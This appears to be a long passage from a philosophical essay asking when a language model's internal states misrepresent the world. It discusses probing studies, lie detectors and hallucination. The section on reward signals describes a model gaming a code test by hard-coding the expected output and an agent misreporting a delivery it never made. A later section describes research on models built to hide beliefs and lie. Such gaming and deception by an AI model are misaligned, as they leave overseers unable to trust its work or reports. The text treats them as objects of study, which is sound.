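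### One state and the whole model

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and lacking it, since pre-training is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, because many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could do impressive things without such states.

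That answers the objection as Grindrod states it, but a marginal procedure may leave most of a model's states unchanged. A state's function can also differ from the function of the whole system. A rat may be trying to reach food while its place cells represent places. Similarly, some of a model's states may represent cities even if the model's function is to predict text. If fine-tuning gives the model the function of answering truthfully, some of its states may still represent only patterns in text.

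In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model as a model in the scientific sense and argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic output that its makers construct. If the makers would accept "Warsaw" as appropriate, the model as a whole is accurate in this respect. That accuracy does not determine what the activation pattern linking Poland with Warsaw represents.

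The pattern presumably came from pre-training. Suppose fine-tuning then included thousands of questions about medicine and none about capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas in which the raters emphasised accuracy, so the pattern would keep whatever function pre-training gave it. It could also survive fine-tuning without helping the model earn any reward, because the usual methods discourage large changes in the model's behaviour.

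A model might represent the capital correctly and still answer "Warsaw". Suppose one of its states tracks where the Polish government is, and another tracks whether the writer of a text is likely to have heard about the move. If the five "Kraków" sentences in every hundred all came from local newspapers, a model with both states could predict "Kraków" in those newspapers and "Warsaw" elsewhere, and its average penalty would fall from 0.29 bits almost to zero. The first state would also help it predict reports about new embassies and rising rents in Kraków. One fact explains many kinds of sentence, which is perhaps the best reason to think that prediction can select for a state about the facts. If raters later taught the model to tell users "Warsaw", its answer would be false even though the first state was accurate.

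On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, models with identical weights can differ in what their states represent. They imagine one model that was pre-trained and fine-tuned, and another that was only pre-trained but by extraordinary luck has the same weights. States that are grounded by fine-tuning in the first model lack that grounding in the second. So if both models answer "Warsaw", a state in the first may misrepresent Poland while its counterpart in the second does not.

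### Running code, checking proofs and acting

By 2026, much training also used rewards that do not depend on a rater's opinion of each answer. Software may run a program the model wrote, check a proof, or record whether an agent completed a task. The table compares these rewards with prediction and ratings.

| Training signal | What the reward depends on | How a wrong result can still earn it |
|---|---|---|
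| Next-token prediction | The next token in a text | The writer was wrong |
| Human ratings | What the raters believe or prefer | The raters are wrong |
| Tests of code | What the program does in the tests | The tests miss a fault |
| Proof checking | Whether each step follows formal rules | The formal statement is not the one people meant |
| A task in a simulation | What happens in the simulation | The simulation differs from the world |
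| A task in the world | What the system's makers measure | The measurement misses a failure |

Running a program shows what it does, whatever anyone believes about it. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts numbers, and the only test supplies 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. A program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass. If the model writes 60 programs that sort and 10 that always print 1, 2, 3, all 70 earn the reward. If a second test used different numbers, only the 60 would earn it.

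Reward selects for passing the check, and it selects for correct programs only to the extent that the model passes by writing them. As with natural selection, a teleosemanticist has to ask why each state persisted. A state that helped to produce the 60 sorting programs may have the function of representing the order of the numbers. A state that produced the other 10 may have the function of representing what the test expects. When this second state leads the model to print 1, 2, 3, the state is accurate even though the program is useless, so a model can cheat on a test without misrepresenting anything.

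Checks can also contain mistakes made by whoever wrote them. If a programmer who has not heard about the move writes a test for a geography program, they will set "Warsaw" as the right answer, and a program that prints "Kraków" will fail. The test compares the program's actual output with what the programmer believes is correct.

Proof checkers leave less room for error. If the checking software works properly, a proof passes only if each step follows from earlier ones by the rules. The remaining risk is that the formal statement is not what people wanted to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof about every number greater than 2 but accidentally also requires the number to be less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so any conclusion about such numbers can be proved, whether or not it holds for every number greater than 2. Proofs also raise a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière's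 first condition, because numbers do not cause anything. A model's states can carry causal information about how the checker will respond, but some other account would have to explain how those states could be about numbers.

When a reward depends on the results of an agent's actions in the world, training can favour actions that fit the facts, whatever people believe. Suppose an agent has to deliver a letter to the Polish parliament and earns a reward only when the parliament sends a receipt. If it goes to Kraków, it fails, even if everyone it meets agrees that Kraków is the capital, and training will weaken the pattern that sent it there. If it trains in a simulation whose designer put the parliament in Kraków, going there succeeds. And if the reward depends on the agent's own report of delivery, training may favour reporting success without making the journey.

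A body makes a difference to grounding only if the results of its actions change the model. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures do not change the language model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think the robot does nothing to ground the language model's states. In their 2026 post, they contrast such systems with newer ones, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language and records of the robot's position and movements. They say at least some internal states of the newer systems persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world.

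When an agent combines a language model with tools and a separate memory, it is less clear what has the content. Suppose the model's weights still link Poland with Warsaw, but the agent searches the news, reads that the capital has moved to Kraków, and answers "Kraków". Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to a planning component or to the whole loop of model and tools, and they suggest that different components may acquire content from different histories. If so, the pattern the weights produce could misrepresent the capital while the agent's notes represent it correctly.

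They also think that the content of a model's state may not correspond to any human concept. A state shaped by prediction, ratings and automatic checks might track something that helped with all three and for which people have no word. A researcher who labelled this state "capital of Poland" would record an error whenever it led to an answer other than "Warsaw", even if the state was doing what training had selected it to do.

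## How to test whether a model misrepresents

When a state inside a language model leads to a false answer, the state may be wrong, or it may be working correctly and a researcher has misread it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) offers a procedure that can sometimes be used to distinguish these cases.

### Harding's three criteria

The procedure applies to one stage of a network's processing, such as the activations at a certain layer. On Harding's account, these activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, later layers use that information to perform a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

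A researcher can test whether a model's activations carry information about a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural, by training a probe to predict this from the activations. If half the test sentences have a singular subject and half have a plural one, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the subject's number. If the probe's average log loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. The probe should also be simple enough that the model's later layers could plausibly do a similar computation. Activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a very powerful probe could compute the subject's number from the preserved input and reveal little about the model.

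To test whether a model uses information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the researcher changes the activations so that plausible probes become less certain about the subject's number, while probes for other properties give roughly the same readings. If the model uses that information, it should then get worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change makes the two equally likely, the model was using information about number. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researcher has disturbed something else, since "was" is also singular.

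One way to test for misrepresentation is to take an error the model makes and see whether changing its activations corrects it. Harding imagines that BERT, after training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher adjusts the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and reruns the later layers. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. If the probability does not change, the mistake probably arose elsewhere. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech in any sentence, it would have no representation to get wrong.

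Correlations alone cannot reveal an error, because one can always widen a state's meaning to include its mistaken causes. Here, one could say the state means "verb, or noun that looks like a verb", which is true of "waltzes". But the later layers treat the word in a way that suits only verbs, which is a reason to reject the wider meaning. This reasoning resembles Millikan's because it depends on what the consumer of a representation needs. Harding wants the procedure to suit several theories, including Neander's and conceptual role theories, but notes that these theories will disagree about some cases. Neander, for example, would usually deny that there was any misrepresentation if the earlier layers worked properly and the input was merely misleading.

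*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. It argues that a test for whether something is a representation need not mention error, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour by itself. That may be right when the only question is whether a state represents anything, but a test for misrepresentation still needs a way to tell whether the state is wrong.

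The procedure also needs a standard for better and worse outputs, which Harding lets the researcher choose. In the example where Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, suppose a researcher changes a model's state from "Warsaw" to "Kraków". If the task is to report the facts, the output improves, so the original state counts as wrong. It doesn't count as wrong if the task is to predict what people write, because the change then makes the output worse. The procedure therefore can't determine what function training gave the state. Harding also accepts that if no intervention can change a model's information about one property without changing its information about another, there may be no fact about which property the activations represent.

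### Changing a square on the board

The best-known experiments of this kind predate Harding's paper and used the network that learned to continue games of Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own and flip it, so a single disc can affect which moves are legal. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

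The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, while a non-linear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the error rate for each kind of probe at the layer where that rate was lowest.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
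| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important comparison because a non-linear probe able to work out the board by itself should have done well on that network too.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different state for one chosen square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, using 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. They counted both missing and illegal moves as errors. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions before the adjustment averaged 2.68 errors for the possible positions and 2.59 for the impossible ones. After the adjustment, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The network therefore calculated legal moves from its record of the board, even for boards that no game could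 have produced.

The researchers had to repeat the change at several layers, because after one change the next layer could restore the original disc. Later layers may have done this because they still had access to unaltered information about the moves, which is a simpler explanation than the network noticing a mistake.

On an informational theory, the probe results alone are evidence of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein say that such a theory explains why probes are relevant to mental representation. Williams's conditions for exploiting a structure also require evidence from the intervention, which shows that later processing responds to the state and that correct predictions depend on the state matching the board. Teleosemanticists can accept that training gave the state a function, but the training history does not settle whether the state represents the board or the list of moves.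 Searle would say that the experiment shows only how the network handles symbols.

Even if the altered state does misrepresent the board, the researchers made it do so. If a surgeon triggers the woman's horse-state with an electrode while she looks at an empty field, her brain is in the wrong state for the field, but she has not mistaken anything for a horse. Similarly, the Othello experiment shows how the network would behave if it had a square wrong, but not that it ever gets one wrong by itself.

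A researcher could apply Harding's test for misrepresentation to the network's own errors. The top prediction of the version trained on championship games was illegal 5.17% of the time. The researcher could take a position where this happened, find a square that the probe decodes incorrectly, correct the activations for that square and see whether the illegal prediction disappears. If it does, the network misrepresented the board. If the probe decodes every square correctly, the fault may lie in how the network computes legal moves.

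The experimenters also chose which property to look for. Li and colleagues used linear probes to look for black and white, and concluded that any representation of the board was not a simple linear one. Nanda and colleagues later found linear directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", which they reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The choice of property affects how many errors one counts. Suppose the network loses track of whose turn it is but otherwise follows the game. It is wrong about every disc if its states mean "mine" and "yours", but it may be wrong only about whose turn it is if they mean "black" and "white".

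### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues looked for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this feature to argue that language models can have a kind of conceptual understanding.

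Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes in those facts. Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a rule that explains them, as a network did when it learned clock arithmetic. They add that models keep cruder methods alongside these, so a correct answer does not show which method produced it.

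The bridge experiment is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because no ordinary input would push it to ten times its maximum. At that strength, a feature that represented the bridge might have much the same effect as one that merely made the model write about the bridge. The model's false statement about its body is also an error the experimenters caused.

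Beckmann and Queloz recognise that a concept needs a difference between correct and incorrect use, and they describe two ways a model could meet this condition. Some philosophers, whose view is close to Brandom's, think it is enough that other people can assess the use. On a teleosemantic view, training must have given the feature the function of representing the bridge, so that activating it for something else is an error. A causal theorist would focus more on which inputs activate the feature. It may respond weakly to similar bridges, so the number of errors depends partly on how strong an activation has to be to count.

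It would be useful to test a mistake that the experimenters did not create. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks like the one in San Francisco. Suppose a model sees a photograph of it, the feature becomes highly active, and the model says the photograph shows San Francisco. If turning the feature down leads the model to name Lisbon instead, the feature caused the mistake. This would be much like the woman's mistake about the cow.

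### Reading truth from activations

Testing whether a model believes a statement is harder than testing whether it represents a disc or a bridge. One approach looks for a difference between the model's activations for true and false statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with probes trained on statements that people had labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method looks for a quantity that behaves like a probability of truth, so that the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1.

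In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, a probe trained on statements without the word "not" could do badly on the same statements with "not" in them. "Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs" (2026) reports an extreme case. It measures a probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on new statements of that kind from the fourth layer onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

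Scoring 0 takes as much information as scoring 1, so these probes had clearly detected something. They had probably detected whether the terms in a statement belong together.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the terms belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | No |

The two properties agree in the first two rows, so training on statements like these cannot separate them. In the last two rows they always disagree, which would reverse the probe's answers.

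Probes trained on ordinary statements also worked well on negated ones in the model's middle layers. Other studies also suggest that probes don't always struggle with negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation did not affect how well its probes separated true from false statements, though it made the model's own judgements of truth less reliable. It still concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Probes' success or failure on negated statements is therefore not enough to show whether models have a general representation of truth.

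Some statements are neither true nor false, or have no settled truth value. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with only two labels often confidently classified such statements as true or false, though they could have given them a probability near 50%. Probes with a third label did substantially better, so some apparent false beliefs in earlier work may have come from the choice of labels.

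Burns's method has a different weakness. If most people think Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they also think it is false that Warsaw is not the capital. Popular opinion therefore satisfies the rule about negation just as the truth does, so a method that relies on the rule may find either one.

Training a probe on true and false labels also makes a model's mistakes harder to find. Suppose a model has beliefs about 1,000 statements and is wrong about 50 of them. A probe that identified its beliefs perfectly would match only 950 of the labels. Training would favour a probe that matched more of them, perhaps by picking up some other clue to the truth, even if that made it a worse measure of what the model believes.

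### Standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) responded to these failures with four requirements for a belief-like state. The state should generally be accurate on subjects the model can be expected to know about. It should be coherent; for example, it shouldn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should mark truth in the same way across subjects. The model should also use the state in producing its output. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

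These four requirements allow for false beliefs. Suppose a state marks true statements about chemistry, history and geography as true and their negations as false, and affects the model's answers. If it still marks "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true after Poland has moved its capital, we have some reason to call this a false belief and not just a faulty measurement. That judgement depends on how accurately the state marks other statements, much as Davidson thinks we can find a person mistaken only against a background of beliefs we take to be true. But a state that always tracks what people commonly say may meet all four requirements without being a belief about the facts, so accuracy tests need to include subjects on which common opinion differs from the facts.

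Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because one cannot pay it for honesty. An economist can ask a person how likely rain is and pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² if it does not, where *x* is her answer. If she thinks the chance is 80%, she can expect 84 cents for saying so and only 80 cents for claiming to be certain, so she has a reason to be honest. A language model cannot receive the money and may not be motivated by it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much about their beliefs. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because agents now carry out long tasks and one hidden number can predict a capable model's decisions across many questions. Still, that number might only summarise behaviour, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a state that the model itself uses.

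A causal theorist would welcome the accuracy requirement, and a conceptual role theorist would put more weight on coherence and use. A teleosemanticist would also ask why training kept the state. Dennett would not require a single internal state, so he could accept that a model has beliefs even if every probe fails.

### Models with hidden beliefs

A test of a belief detector needs cases where someone already knows what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 reasoning models built to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. The belief appeared in the reasoning each model wrote before answering and affected the model's behaviour on tasks it was not trained on. A second set of tests prompted models to lie, with a wide range of motives.

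Cooney compared four detectors. One judged the model's written reasoning, one used the probabilities of its outputs, and two were probes on its activations. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, all four were better at detecting lies caused by a prompt when the model was more capable. On the models with hidden beliefs, both probes and the detector based on probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that judged written reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would give 0.5.

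The judge had an advantage because the researchers had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the same sort of text the judge read. Both might miss a belief that never appeared in a model's reasoning. Cooney concludes that existing detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. The drop in the probes' performance also suggests that much of what they detect in ordinary tests is specific to prompted lying, perhaps the instruction to lie or the role-playing, rather than a conflict between a belief and a statement.

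An interpretationist could accept these hidden beliefs as real because they help predict what the models do on new tasks. Someone who thinks beliefs are particular internal states would say that the hidden beliefs probably exist but that no one has located them yet. On either view, even a perfect lie detector would miss false beliefs, because a model that sincerely reports a false belief is not lying.

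### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Most methods so far look for a concept or a mark of truth. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to find whole propositions and the attitudes a system takes to them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to kill them. If it represents that an earthquake has happened, it matters a great deal whether it believes this or is trying to bring it about.

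Whether a model is in error also depends on its attitude toward what it represents. Suppose a model represents the proposition that Warsaw is the capital of Poland after the move to Kraków. If it believes the proposition, it is wrong. If it is only supposing this to see what would follow, it has made no mistake, like Cummins's mathematician. If it wants Warsaw to be the capital again, its desire is unfulfilled but not mistaken. If it gives Warsaw a probability of 60%, it is neither simply right nor simply wrong, though 10% would be closer to the truth. A researcher who knows only that the proposition is active cannot tell these cases apart.

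Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, which means building a system that records an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. The log would include occurrent attitudes, which are currently active and show up in activations, and dispositional attitudes, such as a belief about France that plays no part in the current conversation. Dispositional attitudes are stored in the weights and would be much harder to list. With such a log, researchers could compare each belief with the facts and see when a false one first appeared. But the log would also consist of representations, so it could misrepresent the model just as the model can misrepresent the world, and someone would need to test its entries independently.

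The proposal has a precedent in work on interpreting people. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings from behaviour. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about a person, Karl, and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Researchers studying a language model are closer to the situation of Lewis's interpreter, because they can inspect every weight and activation. Kripke's sceptic would say that even these facts do not settle what the model means.

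To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also counts "generalized" attitudes. A thermostat might represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70, without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. This makes his project acceptable to more people, including teleosemanticists, who already attribute content to simple devices. Searle could accept a log of a system's attitudes as a useful description but still deny that its entries have original content. Haugeland could accept the entries about goals and still ask whether anything mattered to the system.

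### Two answers in competition

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to track how beliefs change during reasoning in two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They were testing for one of the indicators of consciousness that other researchers had drawn from scientific theories, but they do not claim that passing would show that a model is conscious.

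The researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly by itself, such as what the capital of France is. They then added a false suggestion to each, for example that the capital is New York. To measure each answer's strength, they took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the activation as carrying Paris. An answer's "dominance" was the share of activations that carried it. The table gives the median difference in dominance between the true and false answers for 300 factual questions. A positive number means the true answer was more dominant.

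| Addition to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as a fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| An instruction to trust the model's own knowledge over the user's | −0.01 | 0.26 |
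| An instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The last two prompts also contained the false answer. A neutral mention had much less effect than an assertion, so the measure does not respond only to the presence of the words. A more reliable source also had more effect than a less reliable one, as expected if the measure tracked belief.

The effect of the instructions is harder to explain as a change in belief. Telling someone to treat a user's claims as authoritative gives them a reason to answer "New York", but little reason to believe it. Yet Gemma's score was almost 0.5 lower with that instruction than with the opposite one, while changing the source moved it by 0.18. The measure may therefore track which answer the model is preparing to give, or what it is supposing for the sake of the task. In Chalmers's terms, the method identifies a concept, and researchers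 have to infer the proposition and the attitude.

The researchers tested whether dominance affects the answer by adding activations that carried the answer the model had not chosen. They counted a success if this moved the model's relative preference between the two answers in the intended direction, even if the final answer did not change. Chance would give a success rate of 50%. The actual rate was between 66.7% and 85.4% on factual questions, depending on the model and the answer, and between 67.3% and 82.6% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. This is reasonable evidence that the activations influence the choice, but it is less direct than the Othello result, where the predictions came to fit the altered board almost perfectly.

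An interpretationist could use these scores to help predict a model's answers, and a conceptual role theorist could accept that the states do part of what beliefs do. A teleosemanticist would ask whether training selected the states for tracking facts or for producing an acceptable answer, and the effect of the instructions gives a reason to ask. On the phenomenal theory, none of this evidence shows original content unless the model is conscious.

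The experiment has one advantage over the board-state interventions as a test of error, because the researchers misled the models with text instead of rewriting their activations. If Gemma comes to represent New York as the capital because an encyclopaedia supposedly said so, its mistake resembles that of a person who trusts a bad source. The researchers supplied the misleading evidence, but the model's own processing produced the false state from it.

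The researchers also tested whether models could report these states. They gave each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been in its activations, then asked it to label new questions without telling it what the labels meant. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42–48% of the time and Llama 46–54%, compared with 33% by chance. On the ambiguous pronouns, Llama did hardly better than chance. When the researchers inserted activations carrying the false answer into factual questions without changing the text, Gemma gave that answer the highest label 47% of the time, up from 17%, so its reports depended on more than the wording.

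Bickhard requires a system to be able to detect that one of its states is false. Reporting how dominant an answer is doesn't meet this requirement, because true and false answers can be equally dominant. A closer test would give the model evidence against its dominant answer, such as a map or a failed search, and check whether the state representing that answer changes before the model writes its correction.

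## When a model's false statement is its own error

The computer scientist Adam Kalai finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001 with a dissertation called "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked for the title, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and placed the doctorate at Harvard and MIT, respectively. None of the three systems searched the web.

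ChatGPT's answer could have come about in at least four ways. The model may associate Kalai with the wrong title, as a former colleague might misremember it. It may encode the right title but write another, for example because the user has insisted on it. It may be writing lines for a character, such as a bluffing professor in a story. Or it may have no information about the title and produce one that would be plausible for a machine learning dissertation of the time.

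A model misrepresents Kalai's dissertation in the strict sense only if it links him with the wrong title, because only then does one of its states represent the dissertation inaccurately. If the model links him with the right title but writes a false sentence, its state is still accurate. A model writing the professor's lines represents what the professor would say, and that representation may be perfectly accurate. A model with no information about the title has no content about it that could be inaccurate, although its sentence is still false if Stone and Stojnić are right about words.

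| What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model represents the title wrongly | The same wrong title comes back in new conversations and affects other tasks, such as which thesis the model orders from a library. Correcting the state corrects the answer. |
| It represents the title correctly and writes another | The right title comes back once the pressure to say something else has gone. |
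| It is playing a character | The wrong title disappears when the story ends. |
| It has no representation of the title | Repeated attempts give different titles, and no internal state favours one of them. |

The easiest of these tests is to ask the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this pattern confabulation and takes the incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief.

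The test is less reliable in the other direction. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that has no information about the title will give the same made-up answer every time. A steady answer is therefore only a reason to investigate further, for instance by changing the model's activations, as Harding suggests.

### Guessing and how training rewards it

In the case of the Polish capital, the model's answer was false because the people who wrote its training text were out of date. Kalai and colleagues show that pre-training leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare writing with the apparently easier job of sorting statements into true and false ones. Half the statements to sort are true ones from the text, and half are random falsehoods. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where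 *E* is the number of possible false statements. If *V* is the number of valid ones, then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the text.

Suppose the text never mentions a certain woman's birthday and "I don't know" is excluded as an answer. One date is true and 364 are false. With no information to favor any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the true one, and gets half of the sorting test wrong. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. By the formula, its error rate in writing is therefore at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

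A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never be wrong about a birthday. But it would be bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays, so pre-training makes that answer less likely.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pre-trained model lacks a fact by using a method Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthday has not appeared at all. A pre-trained model should then be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This result assumes an idealised setting in which the facts follow no pattern. It fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, since many texts repeat those facts.

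This provides a mechanism for the fourth explanation. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates does not represent the woman as born on 3 July or any other day. If its probabilities represent anything about her birthday, they accurately represent every date as equally likely. The software then has to pick a token, which produces a false sentence from an accurate state of uncertainty.

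Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a model is 30% sure of an answer and a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If the test also deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing loses 0.4 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose models and methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

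Others have argued that hallucination is unavoidable. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accordingly lists the claim that hallucination is inevitable as a common misconception. The two positions are compatible, because a system that declines to answer fails to match the truth without saying anything false.

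There is also evidence that models have usable signals of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a finding that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This complicates the fourth explanation. Suppose a model has no representation of Kalai's title but does have a state that marks the title as unknown. If it writes a confident answer anyway, the answer conflicts with its correct representation of its own ignorance. If the state instead marks the title as known, the model does misrepresent how much it knows.

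### Whether models are indifferent to truth

The most widely discussed account of such answers in 2024 was that they are bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who cares enough to hide the truth. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the term to chatbots. They distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to deceive the audience about what he is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that a program's output is at least soft bullshit because a program cannot be concerned with truth, and that calling it lying or hallucination misleads the public.

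On this definition, ChatGPT's correct answers are also soft bullshit, so the label cannot explain why a model gets Einstein's dissertation right and Kalai's wrong. Error depends on whether the facts affect the output, and they can affect it even in a system that cares about nothing. A thermometer, for example, has no concern for truth, but its reading depends on the temperature.

Mácha's *Language Without Propositions* (2026) partly accepts the comparison with bullshit. A human bullshitter understands the difference between truth and falsehood and could choose to speak truthfully, but Mácha thinks a language model has no concept of truth to disregard, because it represents meaning at the level of tokens and only sentences or propositions can be true or false. He calls this the truth representation problem and separates it from the truth source problem, which is that neither training text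 nor users reliably supply truths. Solving one would not solve the other. For example, a model trained only on truths could still combine them into a title that no text contains.

If Mácha is right, nothing in ChatGPT represents the claim that the dissertation has a certain title, so ChatGPT cannot have been wrong in the strict sense about the dissertation, and it cannot have hidden the right title. He proposes to fix this by building atomic propositions, the simplest statements of fact, into the basic layer of vectors.

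The birthday example suggests that this would not be enough. A person who can represent propositions still doesn't know a stranger's birthday, and she avoids inventing one because she can tell that she doesn't know it. Mácha could answer that only a system with propositions can mark one of them as unsupported. But then the evidence that models are well calibrated on true-or-false questions counts against him, since it suggests that they already assign something like a probability to whole statements. Results from studies of truth probes are too mixed to settle whether these probabilities reflect a general representation of truth.

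Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, define hallucination by comparing the propositions a reader takes a model's output to claim with those a well-informed person could conclude from reliable human sources in the same situation. The model hallucinates if its output is taken to claim anything that such a person could not conclude from those sources. This definition does not refer to the model's internal states.

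By this standard, a hallucination is an unwarranted statement, even if it happens to be true. A model that correctly guessed a woman's birthday would still have hallucinated if no reliable source recorded the date. If Poland's government moved to Kraków but every reliable source still called Warsaw the capital, the answer "Warsaw" would be false but not a hallucination. The definition is also strict about ambiguous questions. If a model cannot tell whether a user means Warsaw in Poland or Warsaw in Indiana, it can be sure of avoiding hallucination only by making statements that apply to both.

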